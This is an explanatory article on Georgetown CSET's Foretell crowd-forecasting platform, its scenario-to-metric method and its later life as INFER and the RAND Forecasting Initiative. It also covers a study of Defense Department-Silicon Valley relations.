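# CSET Foretell: Georgetown's crowd-forecasting platform on AI and technology competition

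## What was Foretell, and what became of it?

Foretell was a crowd-forecasting pilot project on technology and national security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, opened it to the public in June 2020 and ran it until January 2022, when it became part of a larger program called INFER. Michael Page, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick ran the project, and Cultivate Labs, a forecasting-software company, built and maintained the platform. Registered users estimated, for example, how much the United States and China would trade in the coming year, or how much the US Department of Defense would spend on AI research contracts.

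*Introducing Foretell* (2020), CSET's launch announcement of June 8, framed the project around what the technology-security landscape would look like in 2025. COVID-19 had prompted many bold and sometimes contradictory predictions. The China scholar Orville Schell saw the beginnings of a cold war between Washington and Beijing, while the political scientist Minxin Pei expected the pandemic to expose the brittleness of Xi Jinping's rule. Policymakers could do little with these claims as they stood. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) wrote in *Future Indices* that it is difficult to build on expert predictions like these or to identify the evidence that would support or undermine them. Foretell was an attempt to tie such predictions to things people could count.

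### Crowd forecasting and the Brier score

A crowd forecast begins with a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, such as "What will total US trade in goods with China be in 2021?", which can be settled with Census Bureau figures. A question like "Will relations between the United States and China get worse?" is too vague, because people could disagree about the answer even after the year is over. Each participant assigns a probability to every possible answer, or to every range of values for a quantity such as trade, and the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The platform combines these estimates into a crowd forecast, usually by averaging them. Participants can revise their estimates as news comes in, until the organizers declare the answer and score everyone.

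The usual measure of error is the Brier score. To calculate it, take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome for each possible answer (1 if the answer proved true, 0 if not), square each difference, and add the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2. Some writers count only one side of a yes-or-no question, which halves the score.

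Suppose three people estimate the chance that a country will pass a certain export-control law by the end of the year. They give 50, 70 and 90 percent, so the crowd forecast is 70 percent. If the law passes, the crowd's score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

| Forecast | Score if the law passes | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First person, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second person, 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Third person, 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
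| Average of the three scores | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| Crowd forecast, 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Whether or not the law passes, the crowd does better than its members do on average. This is always true when the members disagree, because squaring the errors gives large misses disproportionate weight and averaging the forecasts reduces those misses. The crowd may not beat its best member, and if nearly all members err in the same direction, the crowd will too.

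Foretell ranked participants by a relative score, which compares a person's error with the crowd's median error on the same questions. A score below zero is better than the median. Without this adjustment, people could raise their rank by choosing easy questions. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the platform under its last owner, forecasts were scored daily and only the last forecast of each day counted, so someone who reached the right view early earned good scores for more days. From April 2021, the platform sent a reminder when a forecast was more than 30 days old, according to Cultivate Labs' *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021).

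### The tournament behind the idea

Much of the evidence for crowd forecasting came from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its aim was to find the best methods for estimating the likelihood of geopolitical events between one month and one year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the University of Pennsylvania professors Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by recruiting thousands of volunteers, training them and aggregating their judgments. When IARPA released the team's data, it highlighted that averaging the forecasts of the historically most accurate forecasters outperforms individuals (IARPA 2017). Training and practice also improved accuracy, and teams that debated their forecasts did better than people working alone.

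The tournament's team called the top 1 or 2 percent of its participants "superforecasters." *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020), written for Foretell's users, repeated the tournament's more famous claim that this group consistently outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. That claim now looks too strong. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reviewed the evidence in *Can policymakers trust forecasters* and judged from a handful of studies that the best forecasters are only slightly better than experts in the field. The case for averaging many trained forecasters does not depend on superforecasters outperforming intelligence analysts.

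Tetlock and Mellers, writing with J. Peter Scoblic in 2017, described a limit of their own method in a sentence that Page and colleagues quote: "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions." A tournament can score a forecast of how often Japanese fighters will scramble against Chinese aircraft by April 30, but not a forecast that the United States and China are drifting into a cold war, which is what an official wants to know about. Tetlock proposed that organizers write clusters of easily scored short-term questions whose answers together would shift the balance in a large debate. Foretell was a simplified version of that proposal.

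### Scenarios, predictors and metrics

CSET's method used scenarios, predictors and metrics. A scenario describes how part of the world might look in three to seven years, such as a new cold war between the United States and China. A predictor is a trend that would signal movement toward the scenario, stated in plain language, such as "increasing U.S.-China tensions". A metric is a measurable quantity or event that stands in for the predictor over the next three to 18 months and that forecasters can be asked about. As metrics for rising tensions, CSET suggested total US-China trade by the end of 2020, or the likelihood of military conflict in the South China Sea by September 30 of that year.

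CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor because no single metric captures one. Trade, for example, can fall because of a recession as easily as because of political tensions. To measure tensions with China, its analysts added the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the country in a 2021 Pew survey and the share of O visas (a category for people of extraordinary ability) that would go to Chinese nationals. They asked the crowd the visa question twice, once assuming Donald Trump won the 2020 election and once assuming Joe Biden did. Other questions covered the combined revenue of five large technology companies, job postings requiring machine-learning skills, and the share of software-engineering jobs open to remote workers.

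Subject-matter experts inside and outside CSET proposed the scenarios and their predictors, and any user could suggest metrics. CSET began with three scenarios for 2025 that differed in the level of US-China tension and the health of the American AI industry. It compared the crowd's answers with projections from past data. The news site Axios, which saw the resulting report before publication, described the design in *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) as a way to avoid crowds' weakness on big questions.

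### The crowd

About 1,000 people had registered by October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. Cultivate Labs helped recruit them, and student "ambassadors" volunteered with the project. Registrations had grown to nearly 2,000 by late 2021.

Fewer people made forecasts than registered. Pineda reported that by November 2020 a little more than 500 forecasters had received accuracy scores, on 20 questions. The season tables of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Foretell's eventual successor, rank 152 people for the first season and 397 for the second, presumably because people had to forecast more than occasionally to be ranked. The same tables date the first season from February 24, 2020, more than three months before the public launch, so some forecasting was already under way when CSET announced the project.

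The early leaders whom Pineda interviewed were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. They started with how often similar things had happened before, adjusted for the particulars of the case, and then kept revising in small steps. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher who then held first place, revised his forecasts about once a week and considered a change of five to ten percentage points large. He and two teammates picked two questions each week, researched them separately and argued over their estimates for an hour on Sundays.

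In April 2021 CSET and Cultivate Labs added a paid tier. They invited 50 "pro forecasters" to take a course in probabilistic forecasting and paid them monthly for at least ten hours of work a month. They chose most of them from first-season forecasters who had participated extensively and scored well on at least ten questions (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*). They kept a few places for people with high rankings on two other forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Anyone hoping to fill a later vacancy had to forecast regularly and beat the median on most scored questions. The pros used the same site as everyone else, with a badge identifying them. Comparisons of Foretell's accuracy before and after April 2021 therefore involve somewhat different crowds, because the volunteers were joined by people the organizers had screened, trained and paid.

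### From CSET to INFER

A successor to Foretell had funding months before CSET gave up the platform. Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*, a grant record dated September 2021, shows a two-year award of $7,993,780 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. The money went to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a US government-funded research center at the University of Maryland, for two forecasting platforms in a project led by Adam Russell, the laboratory's chief scientist.

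*Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) announced to Foretell's users on January 31, 2022, that their site had joined Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk (INFER), which ARLIS and Cultivate Labs would run together. Russell reported that more than 2,000 people had taken part in Foretell. They could use their existing logins on the new public site, one of several that the program planned to operate.

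When Foretell became INFER, its purpose changed more than its software. CSET had been testing a research method, and its analysts and outside contributors chose the scenarios. INFER was to take its questions from US government policymakers and produce forecasts to support policy guidance and decisions about resources. The subjects also widened, from technology competition and defense to a list that included US competitiveness in AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change.

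The scenario method survived only in part. INFER seems to have kept CSET's practice of breaking big questions into small ones, but not its arithmetic for combining the answers. Foretell's questions moved to INFER, whose site years later still listed a topic called "Formerly on Foretell" and another for CSET's study of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. INFER also promised to help officials "identify, decompose, and prioritize" the large issues they needed to watch, which was the first step of CSET's procedure. But Russell's announcement contains nothing about scenarios, predictors or comparisons with historical projections, and neither do RAND's later announcements.

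### RAND and the closure

INFER had been running for two years when RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government, took it over in February 2024. RAND kept Cultivate Labs as its partner and renamed the program the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) that September. In its notice of the change, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) described Open Philanthropy's earlier support as seed funding and listed sites on classified government networks as a goal.

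In August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $3.4 million over two years, less than half of what ARLIS had received for the same length of time. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the gift at his discretion, and he assigned it to a platform where professional forecasters and RAND staff would inform RAND's own work. Matheny had been the founding director of CSET and, before that, the director of IARPA.

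Under RAND, the forecasts mainly informed the organization's researchers and, through them, government sponsors. The questions moved further from Foretell's original subject. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes work on Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections, security in Africa, and China's ability to make advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. By the site's own count, people in 66 countries made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in 2024. RAND kept a group of 50 pro forecasters and hired six of them to coach its analysts.

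The program has since closed. OECD's *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (2025) records a masterclass on December 16, 2025, in which Christopher Dictus of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) taught the method to government foresight staff. The site was still taking proposals for new questions in early March 2026. By August 1, 2026, a read-only archive had replaced it, with a notice from RFI that the program had concluded. Neither the closing date nor the reason is public.

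Funding is an obvious possible cause. RAND's two-year gift dated from August 2024, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says its Forecasting Fund stopped being active on March 30, 2026, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds. The dates are consistent with that explanation, but neither organization has publicly connected the two events.

RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts, 409 published questions and 298 scored questions over seven seasons. These totals almost certainly include Foretell's, because the platform's season tables begin with Foretell's 2020 and 2021 seasons and continue with one a year, which makes seven by 2026 only if those two are counted. Foretell's share is harder to establish because the archive doesn't break the totals down by owner. If the tallies use the same definitions, 2024 alone accounts for about 16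 percent of the forecasts and 30 percent of the questions, so Foretell can't account for all or nearly all of the activity.

### Use by government

INFER named the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the State Department among the bodies it supported. According to RFI's review of 2024, an unnamed US government client received forecasts on economic crises in South America and Africa, the risk of hostile action in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, China's AI technology, and the conflict in Syria. RAND's semiconductor researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of their own analysts and expected the results to inform policy proposals. This is evidence that officials and researchers received forecasts and wanted them. None of it shows that a particular forecast changed a decision, though agencies that work on such subjects would seldom publish such evidence.

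In December 2021, before it handed the platform over, CSET wrote that crowd forecasting had "yet to find a regular home in the policymaker tool kit". It explained that policymakers care about big questions that no one can forecast directly, and that a probability alone lacks the context to show why it matters. If that explanation is right, the solution is better questions, and INFER took a step in that direction by letting policymakers define them.

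*Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) policy memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, accepts part of this account. It argues that IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. But it gives more weight to problems within the agencies. It says that attempts to bring probabilities and forecasting training into intelligence analysis had "fallen flat due in large part to internal politics", and that busy analysts had little incentive to take part without support from their leaders. FAS recommended that officials help write the questions, that regular intelligence briefings include forecasts, and that someone check afterward whether the forecasts had influenced decisions. It named RFI as a possible home for the new program. INFER had already announced in 2022 that policymakers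 would help write its questions, which suggests that their involvement was not enough by itself.

IFP found that policymakers friendly to forecasting had not treated it as a top priority in a crisis, and cited the British government's experience during COVID-19. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), all of RAND, recommended in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting supplement the techniques intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. They say explicitly that it should not replace them.

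Others doubted that the effort deserved more money. In the 2026 essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, but could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which he founded with Tetlock and others, replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions but that much of the evidence was confidential. Another participant answered that the organizations receiving the funding bear the burden of proof.

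## How did Foretell connect small forecasts to large scenarios?

Foretell worked backward from descriptions of the world in 2025 to questions that a crowd could answer within about 18 months. CSET published the descriptions the week Foretell launched, and in October 2020 Page and colleagues used them to demonstrate the whole procedure.

### The three scenarios for 2025

CSET built the scenarios with a standard scenario-planning technique. It picked the two issues it considered most important for technology and security policy, US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry, and defined two possible outcomes for each. This gave four combinations, and CSET kept three.

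| | US-China tensions rise | US-China tensions fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry booms | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated |
| AI industry declines | Domestic & Securitized | Left out |

*Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes each scenario as if looking back from 2025. In Domestic & Securitized, the world economy declined through 2021 and never recovered. The United States and China have clashed in the South China Sea and cut nearly all their economic ties. Fewer skilled workers cross borders, and strategic industries such as chipmaking have moved away from global supply chains. Private money for speculative AI projects has dried up while defense funding has grown, and AI research has become less open, partly because defense grants restrict publication.

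In Virtually Integrated, the economy rebounded after 2020 and commercial interests in free trade calmed relations with China. Technology companies that began hiring remote workers during the pandemic kept doing so and now have global workforces. The pandemic also made people familiar with automation, from health screening to driverless cars, and demand for it led to a surge in private investment.

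Tense Economic-Security Balance combines the same technology boom with rising tensions and growing defense budgets in both countries. The defining issue in American politics is how to balance economic and security interests. The industry wants foreign talent and free trade, and its control of technologies with both civilian and military uses has made it bolder in resisting restrictions on either.

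Aiken and Page omitted the combination of low tensions and a weak AI industry. They thought its most likely cause was an "AI winter", a period in which progress and funding decline sharply, and that AI would then be less central to security policy. In the October brief, CSET instead explained that it had consulted experts and judged the combination unlikely.

Each scenario calls for different policies. For example, a globally integrated AI industry changes the role of export controls, and a remote workforce changes the role of immigration rules. Officials can look for policies that would hold up in all three scenarios, but such hedging takes a lot of resources, so they would benefit from knowing when one scenario becomes more likely than the others. Outsiders also wrote scenarios for Foretell. In *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI,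 imagined authoritarian countries dominating the market for surveillance technology. In *Tech Companies Threaten Democracy* (2020), Maia Nikoladze, a Georgetown student, turned a warning by the journalist Naomi Klein into metrics.

### From scenarios to questions

The procedure had five steps: break a scenario into predictors, find metrics for each predictor, collect past data and crowd forecasts, estimate the trend departure, and aggregate the results. In October 2020, Tetlock and Scoblic argued again in *Foreign Affairs* for the question clusters that had inspired Foretell's method. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction*, they argued that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow, and that forecasters could combine the two by answering questions that give early signs of which scenario is emerging. In Axios' example, someone who wanted to know whether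 the pandemic would end quickly or last for years could ask how likely it was that an effective vaccine would be available by the next spring.

Choosing the questions is the hard part. Tetlock (2015) pointed out in *Edge Master Class 2015* that researchers had well-developed ways to measure the accuracy of forecasts but not the quality of questions.

Aiken and Page listed seven predictors for Domestic & Securitized and eight for each of the other two scenarios. Many predictors were the same trends in opposite directions. For instance, falling commercial investment in AI research would point to Domestic & Securitized and rising investment to the other two, so one set of questions could inform all three scenarios. Other predictors were harder to turn into questions. Tense Economic-Security Balance depended on political conflicts, such as disputes over research openness or skilled migration.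 For three of its eight predictors, the metrics column contained only a request for suggestions. For the debate over privacy and security, the metric was a count of news articles.

Once they had a metric, CSET's analysts gathered its past values and showed them to the forecasters along with the question. The analysts then had two estimates of the metric's future value, one from the crowd and one from the historical data alone.

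### Calculating trend departure

Page and colleagues calculated the historical projection by exponential smoothing, which extends a series into the future and gives recent values more weight than old ones. The method estimates the series' current level and its trend, meaning how much it grows or shrinks each period. Each new data point moves both estimates part of the way toward the values it implies. The projection for two years ahead is the current level plus twice the current trend, adjusted for seasonality where needed. It has a 95 percent confidence interval, the range that should contain the actual value 19 times out of 20 if the past pattern continues. The interval is wider for more erratic series.

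Trend departure is the gap between the projection and the actual or forecast value, divided by the size of this interval. Dividing by the interval puts trade, visas and opinion polls on a common scale and makes a moderate change count for more in a series that has always been steady.

Trade between the United States and China was the brief's main example. In 2019 the two countries traded $560 billion in goods, while the historical projection was about $669 billion. For 2021 the crowd predicted $505 billion, compared with a projection of about $647 billion.

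| | Gap below projection | Size of interval | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, actual trade | $109 billion | $71 billion | 1.5 |
| 2021, crowd forecast | $142 billion | $156 billion | 0.9 |

The gap for 2021 is larger in dollars but smaller as a trend departure, because the anomalous 2019 figure made the series look more erratic and widened the interval by which the gap is divided. The measure therefore becomes less sensitive after a shock. With the earlier interval, the crowd's forecast for 2021 would have been a departure of 2.0.

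Page and colleagues called trend departure a "surprise factor", a signal that an analyst should stop and reconsider. How large a surprise 0.9 represents is unclear, because the brief is ambiguous about whether the size of the interval is its full width or the distance from the projection to either edge. The crowd's forecast for 2021 lies well outside the expected range if the size is the full width, but just inside it if the size is the distance to the edge.

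A trend departure also does not indicate whether the metric is rising or falling. The crowd expected trade to grow slightly, from $491 billion in 2020 to $505 billion in 2021, but CSET counted the forecast as a sign of increasing tensions because it was so far below the projection. Tensions that had worsened steadily for years could keep worsening at the same pace and produce a departure of zero.

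### The October 2020 results

The brief included crowd forecasts for 11 metrics, which CSET grouped under five predictors. A positive number means the crowd expected more movement in the stated direction than the historical projection showed.

| Predictor | Metrics and their trend departures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing US-China tensions | Less trade, 0.9; fewer O visas for Chinese nationals, 1.1; more unfavorable views of China, 0.5; more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace, 0 | 0.6 |
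| Increasing defense investment in AI research | Contracts, 0.4; grants, 0 | 0.2 |
| Increasing commercial investment in AI research | Big technology companies' revenue, 0.3; private fundraising, 0.3; machine-learning job postings, 0 | 0.2 |
| Increasing skilled migration | H-1B work visas at big technology companies, −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Increasing remote technology work | Software-engineering jobs open to remote workers, 5.2 | 5.2 |

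The figure for tensions is a simple average, (0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625, or about 0.6. Page and colleagues also showed how different weights change the figure. An analyst who thought trade especially important and the airspace metric unimportant could give trade 50 percent of the weight, the airspace metric 10 percent and the other two 20 percent each, which gives 0.45 + 0 + 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.77, or about 0.8.

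There was a good case for giving the airspace metric less weight, because the deadline for its question about Japanese sorties had passed more than five months before the brief appeared. Without that metric, the simple average of the other three is also about 0.8.

Page and colleagues concluded from these results that the two high-tension scenarios, Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance, were the most likely. Both scenarios involve rising tensions and rising defense investment in AI, and the crowd expected both trends to exceed their projections. The mild increase in commercial investment favored Tense Economic-Security Balance. CSET called the findings preliminary and expected later questions about globalization and friction between the Defense Department and the technology industry to help distinguish between the two scenarios.

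### Testing the conclusion

This reading of the results leaves out remote work, which had by far the largest departure in the table. Growth in remote work was a predictor of Virtually Integrated, the scenario CSET considered least likely of the three, and counted against Domestic & Securitized. It did not predict Tense Economic-Security Balance either way.

CSET did not calculate scores for the scenarios, but its figures are enough for a rough test. The averages below weight a scenario's predictors equally and count a departure as positive if it points toward the scenario and negative if it points away. Virtually Integrated requires falling tensions, less defense investment, and more commercial investment, migration, and remote work. Its average is (−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 5.2) / 5 = 0.86.

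| Scenario | All predictors | Without remote work | Remote work capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually Integrated | +0.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Domestic & Securitized | −0.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

With every predictor included, the scenario that CSET ranked last comes first, and one of CSET's two favorites comes last. Without remote work, the results match CSET's conclusion. If remote work counts for no more than 1, Tense Economic-Security Balance leads and the other two are nearly tied. That scenario's score is the same in every column only because remote work is not among its predictors, and the score uses three of the eight predictors that Aiken and Page listed for it.

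Page and colleagues said they did not combine the predictors into a score for each scenario because they had too few metrics and predictors. Another round of averaging, they argued, would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them without adding insight. The test supports their caution about scores, but it also casts doubt on their conclusion. Calling two scenarios the most likely requires deciding how much each predictor counts, and CSET in effect gave remote work no weight without explaining why. A good explanation would have been that the pandemic had pushed companies into remote hiring, and would have done so whether the world was heading toward cooperation with China or a cold war.

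The brief also plays down technical choices, such as which algorithm makes the projection or how to put different metrics on a common scale. Foretell was looking for big changes, which should be visible whatever the method. That is reasonable for a single metric, since remote work would probably have been far above trend by any calculation. The argument fails once analysts average departures from trend, because the exact size of the largest one can then determine the result. The scenario that ranks first depends on whether remote work counts as 5.2 or 1.

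The 5.2 may also have been wrong. It came from a question about job postings in the first quarter of 2021, and CSET later voided its question for that quarter because of an error in the historical data it had reported. If the projection used the same data, the largest number in the brief is unreliable.

### Other objections

To get the probability of a scenario from even a correct trend departure, an analyst would need to know how likely the departure is under each scenario. Suppose that Virtually Integrated and Domestic & Securitized seem equally likely at first, and that a surge in remote work has a 90 percent chance of occurring on the way to the first and a 30 percent chance on the way to the second. Seeing the surge should then raise the probability of Virtually Integrated from 50 to 75 percent. But if the pandemic makes the surge 90 percent likely in both cases, seeing it should not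 change the probabilities, however far it is above trend. Foretell's method had no step for estimating these chances. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting much larger dangers, makes the related point that tracking short-run events helps only if they are real precursors of the outcome.

Metrics can also fail to capture the concept they are meant to measure. The number of H-1B visas at five large companies is a weak measure of skilled migration, and travel restrictions could reduce the number of Chinese visa holders without any change in relations between the U.S. and Chinese governments. CSET's remedy was to use several metrics per predictor, but in October 2020 two of the five predictors, migration and remote work, had only one each.

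The weights are also arbitrary, as the brief's example shows. Page and colleagues published their data and model so that others could try different choices. For tensions, the choice of weights hardly matters, because none of the four metrics points in the opposite direction from the others and any set of weights gives a result between 0 and 1.1. The choice matters much more when predictors conflict, as they do for Virtually Integrated and Domestic & Securitized.

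Forecasters might also distort their answers to promote a policy they favor. Page and colleagues acknowledged that this would undermine the system, but they thought the risk was best handled in concrete cases and was too small in the abstract to outweigh the potential benefits. They were probably right for a pilot with little influence on policy. If one dishonest participant among 100 answers 100 percent instead of 50, the average moves by only half a percentage point. Ten working together could move it by five points, and they would have more reason to try if officials began to act on the forecasts.

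These objections are less serious for the two more modest uses that Page and colleagues had in mind. The first was to help analysts locate their disagreements by reducing a policy dispute to measurable uncertainties, such as the effect of an export control on American chipmakers. The second was to provide early warning. Two officials might disagree about whether the country was heading toward Domestic & Securitized but agree about what to do if it was, and dozens of regularly updated metrics could alert them to a change. Such warnings only have to prompt officials to look more closely, but the metrics still have to respond to the right events.

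### The chip scenarios

In December 2020, Saif Khan and Michael Page applied the method to a narrower subject in a post for CSET. China imported its most advanced chips, mainly from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and depended on American, Japanese and Dutch equipment to make its own. Khan and Page combined two variables, China's access to foreign chips and its access to foreign chipmaking equipment, and this time kept all four combinations.

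| | China can buy foreign equipment | Export controls restrict equipment |
|---|---|---|
| China can buy foreign chips | China imports chips while building up its own industry | China remains dependent on imported chips |
| Export controls restrict chips | China expands its own production, much of it of older types | China loses access to advanced chips, and global supply chains split in two |

The metrics for access to chips were China's total chip imports, US chip exports to China, and changes in chip export policy. The metrics for access to equipment were China's total equipment imports, US equipment exports to China, the share of revenue that the world's top five toolmakers earned in China, and changes in equipment export policy. The two predictors were also the two axes of the table, so analysts could place the world in it without weighing one predictor against another. This was an advantage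 over the 2025 scenarios, where they had to weigh remote work against trade.

Export policy has since moved unevenly toward the scenario in which China loses access to advanced chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States restricted both advanced chips and the equipment to make them in 2022, tightened the rules over the next two years, and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls. It then relaxed some of the chip controls, approving sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip modified for the Chinese market, in August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also allowed case-by-case licenses for the H200. By August 2026, China was limiting H200 deliveries through its own import licenses, according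 to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, the United States tightened its rules again to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centers in other countries, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

China has kept much more of its access to equipment. Its imports reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*. Direct equipment imports from the United States fell by more than a third that year, to about $2 billion, which would have made one of the seven metrics misleading. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that the three largest American toolmakers still earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal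 2025, in part because they had moved production to Malaysia and Singapore. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allied countries 150 days to match US restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. It was still pending in October, when IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the Dutch government wanted it dropped.

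## Could the crowd settle a disagreement among experts?

CSET's analysts had decided which trends mattered for the 2025 scenarios, so the crowd's forecasts did not necessarily address the questions that divided policymakers. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) started instead from an existing dispute over whether relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would get better or worse. The department had set up the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to speed the military's adoption of commercial technology. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work for the department, and headlines about a culture clash followed. By 2021, people who worked on the subject disagreed about how deep the rift was and whether it was closing.

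In the new study, these stakeholders in effect chose what to forecast, and the crowd made the forecasts. The stakeholders also made their own forecasts for comparison. An official could compare the crowd's estimate of a 15 percent chance of a shooting in the South China Sea with the stakeholders' average of 24 percent and their individual answers, which ranged from 1 to 71 percent.

### How the study worked

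CSET listed people with informed and differing views, then used Elicit, an AI research assistant, to find others like them. The 17 who answered its survey included employees of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, former defense officials, and a staff member of the House Armed Services Committee. In interviews, CSET asked stakeholders what would count as a better or worse relationship. It then asked them to imagine that five years had passed and relations were better or worse than they had expected, and to give the most likely reasons.

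The answers produced two outcome measures of the state of the relationship, contracts between the two sides and the department's access to technical talent. They also produced six factors that might change the relationship: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technological capabilities, the strength of the US technology sector, political polarization, public distrust of the military and government, and protests in Silicon Valley. CSET chose 19 metrics to stand in for these eight items.

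Ten of the 17 stakeholders (the "optimists" below) expected relations to improve over five years. Five expected no change and two expected relations to worsen. Page combined these seven into one group (the "skeptics" below).

For metrics with past data, stakeholders picked one of five bands around the historical projection, from "much below trend" to "much above trend". Page averaged the midpoints of the bands. If one person chose "on trend" (the 50th percentile of the projection's range) and another "above trend" (the 78th), the average was the 64th percentile, which he could convert to a value such as a dollar amount or a number of jets scrambled. For yes-or-no events, stakeholders gave a probability. Crowd members gave exact figures. By November 4, 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

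### Forecast disagreements and factor disagreements

Two officials may agree that Chinese aggression would push technology companies and the Pentagon together, but disagree about how much aggression to expect. Page calls this a forecast disagreement. An accurate crowd can help settle it, because the dispute is about what will happen.

They may instead agree that technology companies will keep growing but disagree about the effect. One might think richer companies have more to offer the military, and the other that they need its money less. This is a factor disagreement, and even a perfect forecast of revenue would not resolve it.

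The stakeholders mostly agreed about what would improve or harm relations. Of the 17, 82 percent thought more Chinese aggression would improve them, and 76 percent thought more protests would harm them. They split only over the technology sector, with four thinking a stronger sector would help and five thinking it would hurt. All four who thought it would help were optimists. Page reports a p-value of 0.07 for this difference between the groups, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time.

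### Where the two groups differed

The groups' forecasts differed by a statistically significant amount on three metrics. Two of them concern Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft.

| Metric | Optimists | Skeptics | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Five companies' revenue, year to mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
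| Five companies' defense contracts, year to mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | about $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The crowd agreed with the skeptics on all three. Page advised stakeholders to ask how their view of the whole relationship would change if the other group turned out to be right about these trends.

The crowd agreed with neither group on several other metrics. It gave a 25 percent chance that employees of one of the five companies would protest against their employer's defense work within a year, while the optimists gave 38 percent and the skeptics 56 percent. The crowd also expected more political polarization than either group did, and more Defense Innovation Unit "transitions", the unit's term for prototypes that lead to production contracts.

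These forecasts had mixed implications for relations, since the stakeholders considered fewer protests and more transitions good and more polarization bad. Page did not weight the factors, and CSET did not ask the crowd the overall question, so the study can't show which side of the main dispute the crowd favored.

### Weaknesses in the inference

Seventeen hand-picked people are too few to represent expert opinion. They included Igor Mikolic-Torreira of CSET and Catherine Aiken, who helped run Foretell. A single answer could also move a group's average. If one of the seven skeptics had chosen "above trend" instead of "on trend", their average would have risen by four percentile points.

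The number of comparisons is another problem. With 19 metrics and the usual 5 percent threshold, about one difference should look significant by chance even if the groups hold identical views. Three or more would appear about 7 percent of the time if the metrics were independent, and probably more often in practice, because some overlap. The evidence for the pattern is therefore weak, though the pattern may be real.

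Even if all three differences are real, only one explains the dispute in the way the method requires. A difference in forecasts matters only when both sides agree about the trend's effect. They did not agree about the effect of a stronger technology sector, so the gap over revenue explains little. The value of contracts measures the outcome itself, so people who expect better relations will expect more contracts almost by definition. That leaves the difference over confidence in the military, where 65 percent of stakeholders agreed that rising distrust would do harm.

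The confidence metric changed during the study. *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021), published in August, reported an average stakeholder forecast of 19 percent for a question about distrust of the military. The December brief uses a Gallup survey with different answer options and gives a stakeholder average of 29 percent. Page does not explain whether the stakeholders answered a second time. The August post also classed disagreement over big tech contracts as "low", because only one of the five bands attracted more than a fifth of the stakeholders. In December, the contracts metric was one of the study's three main disagreements.

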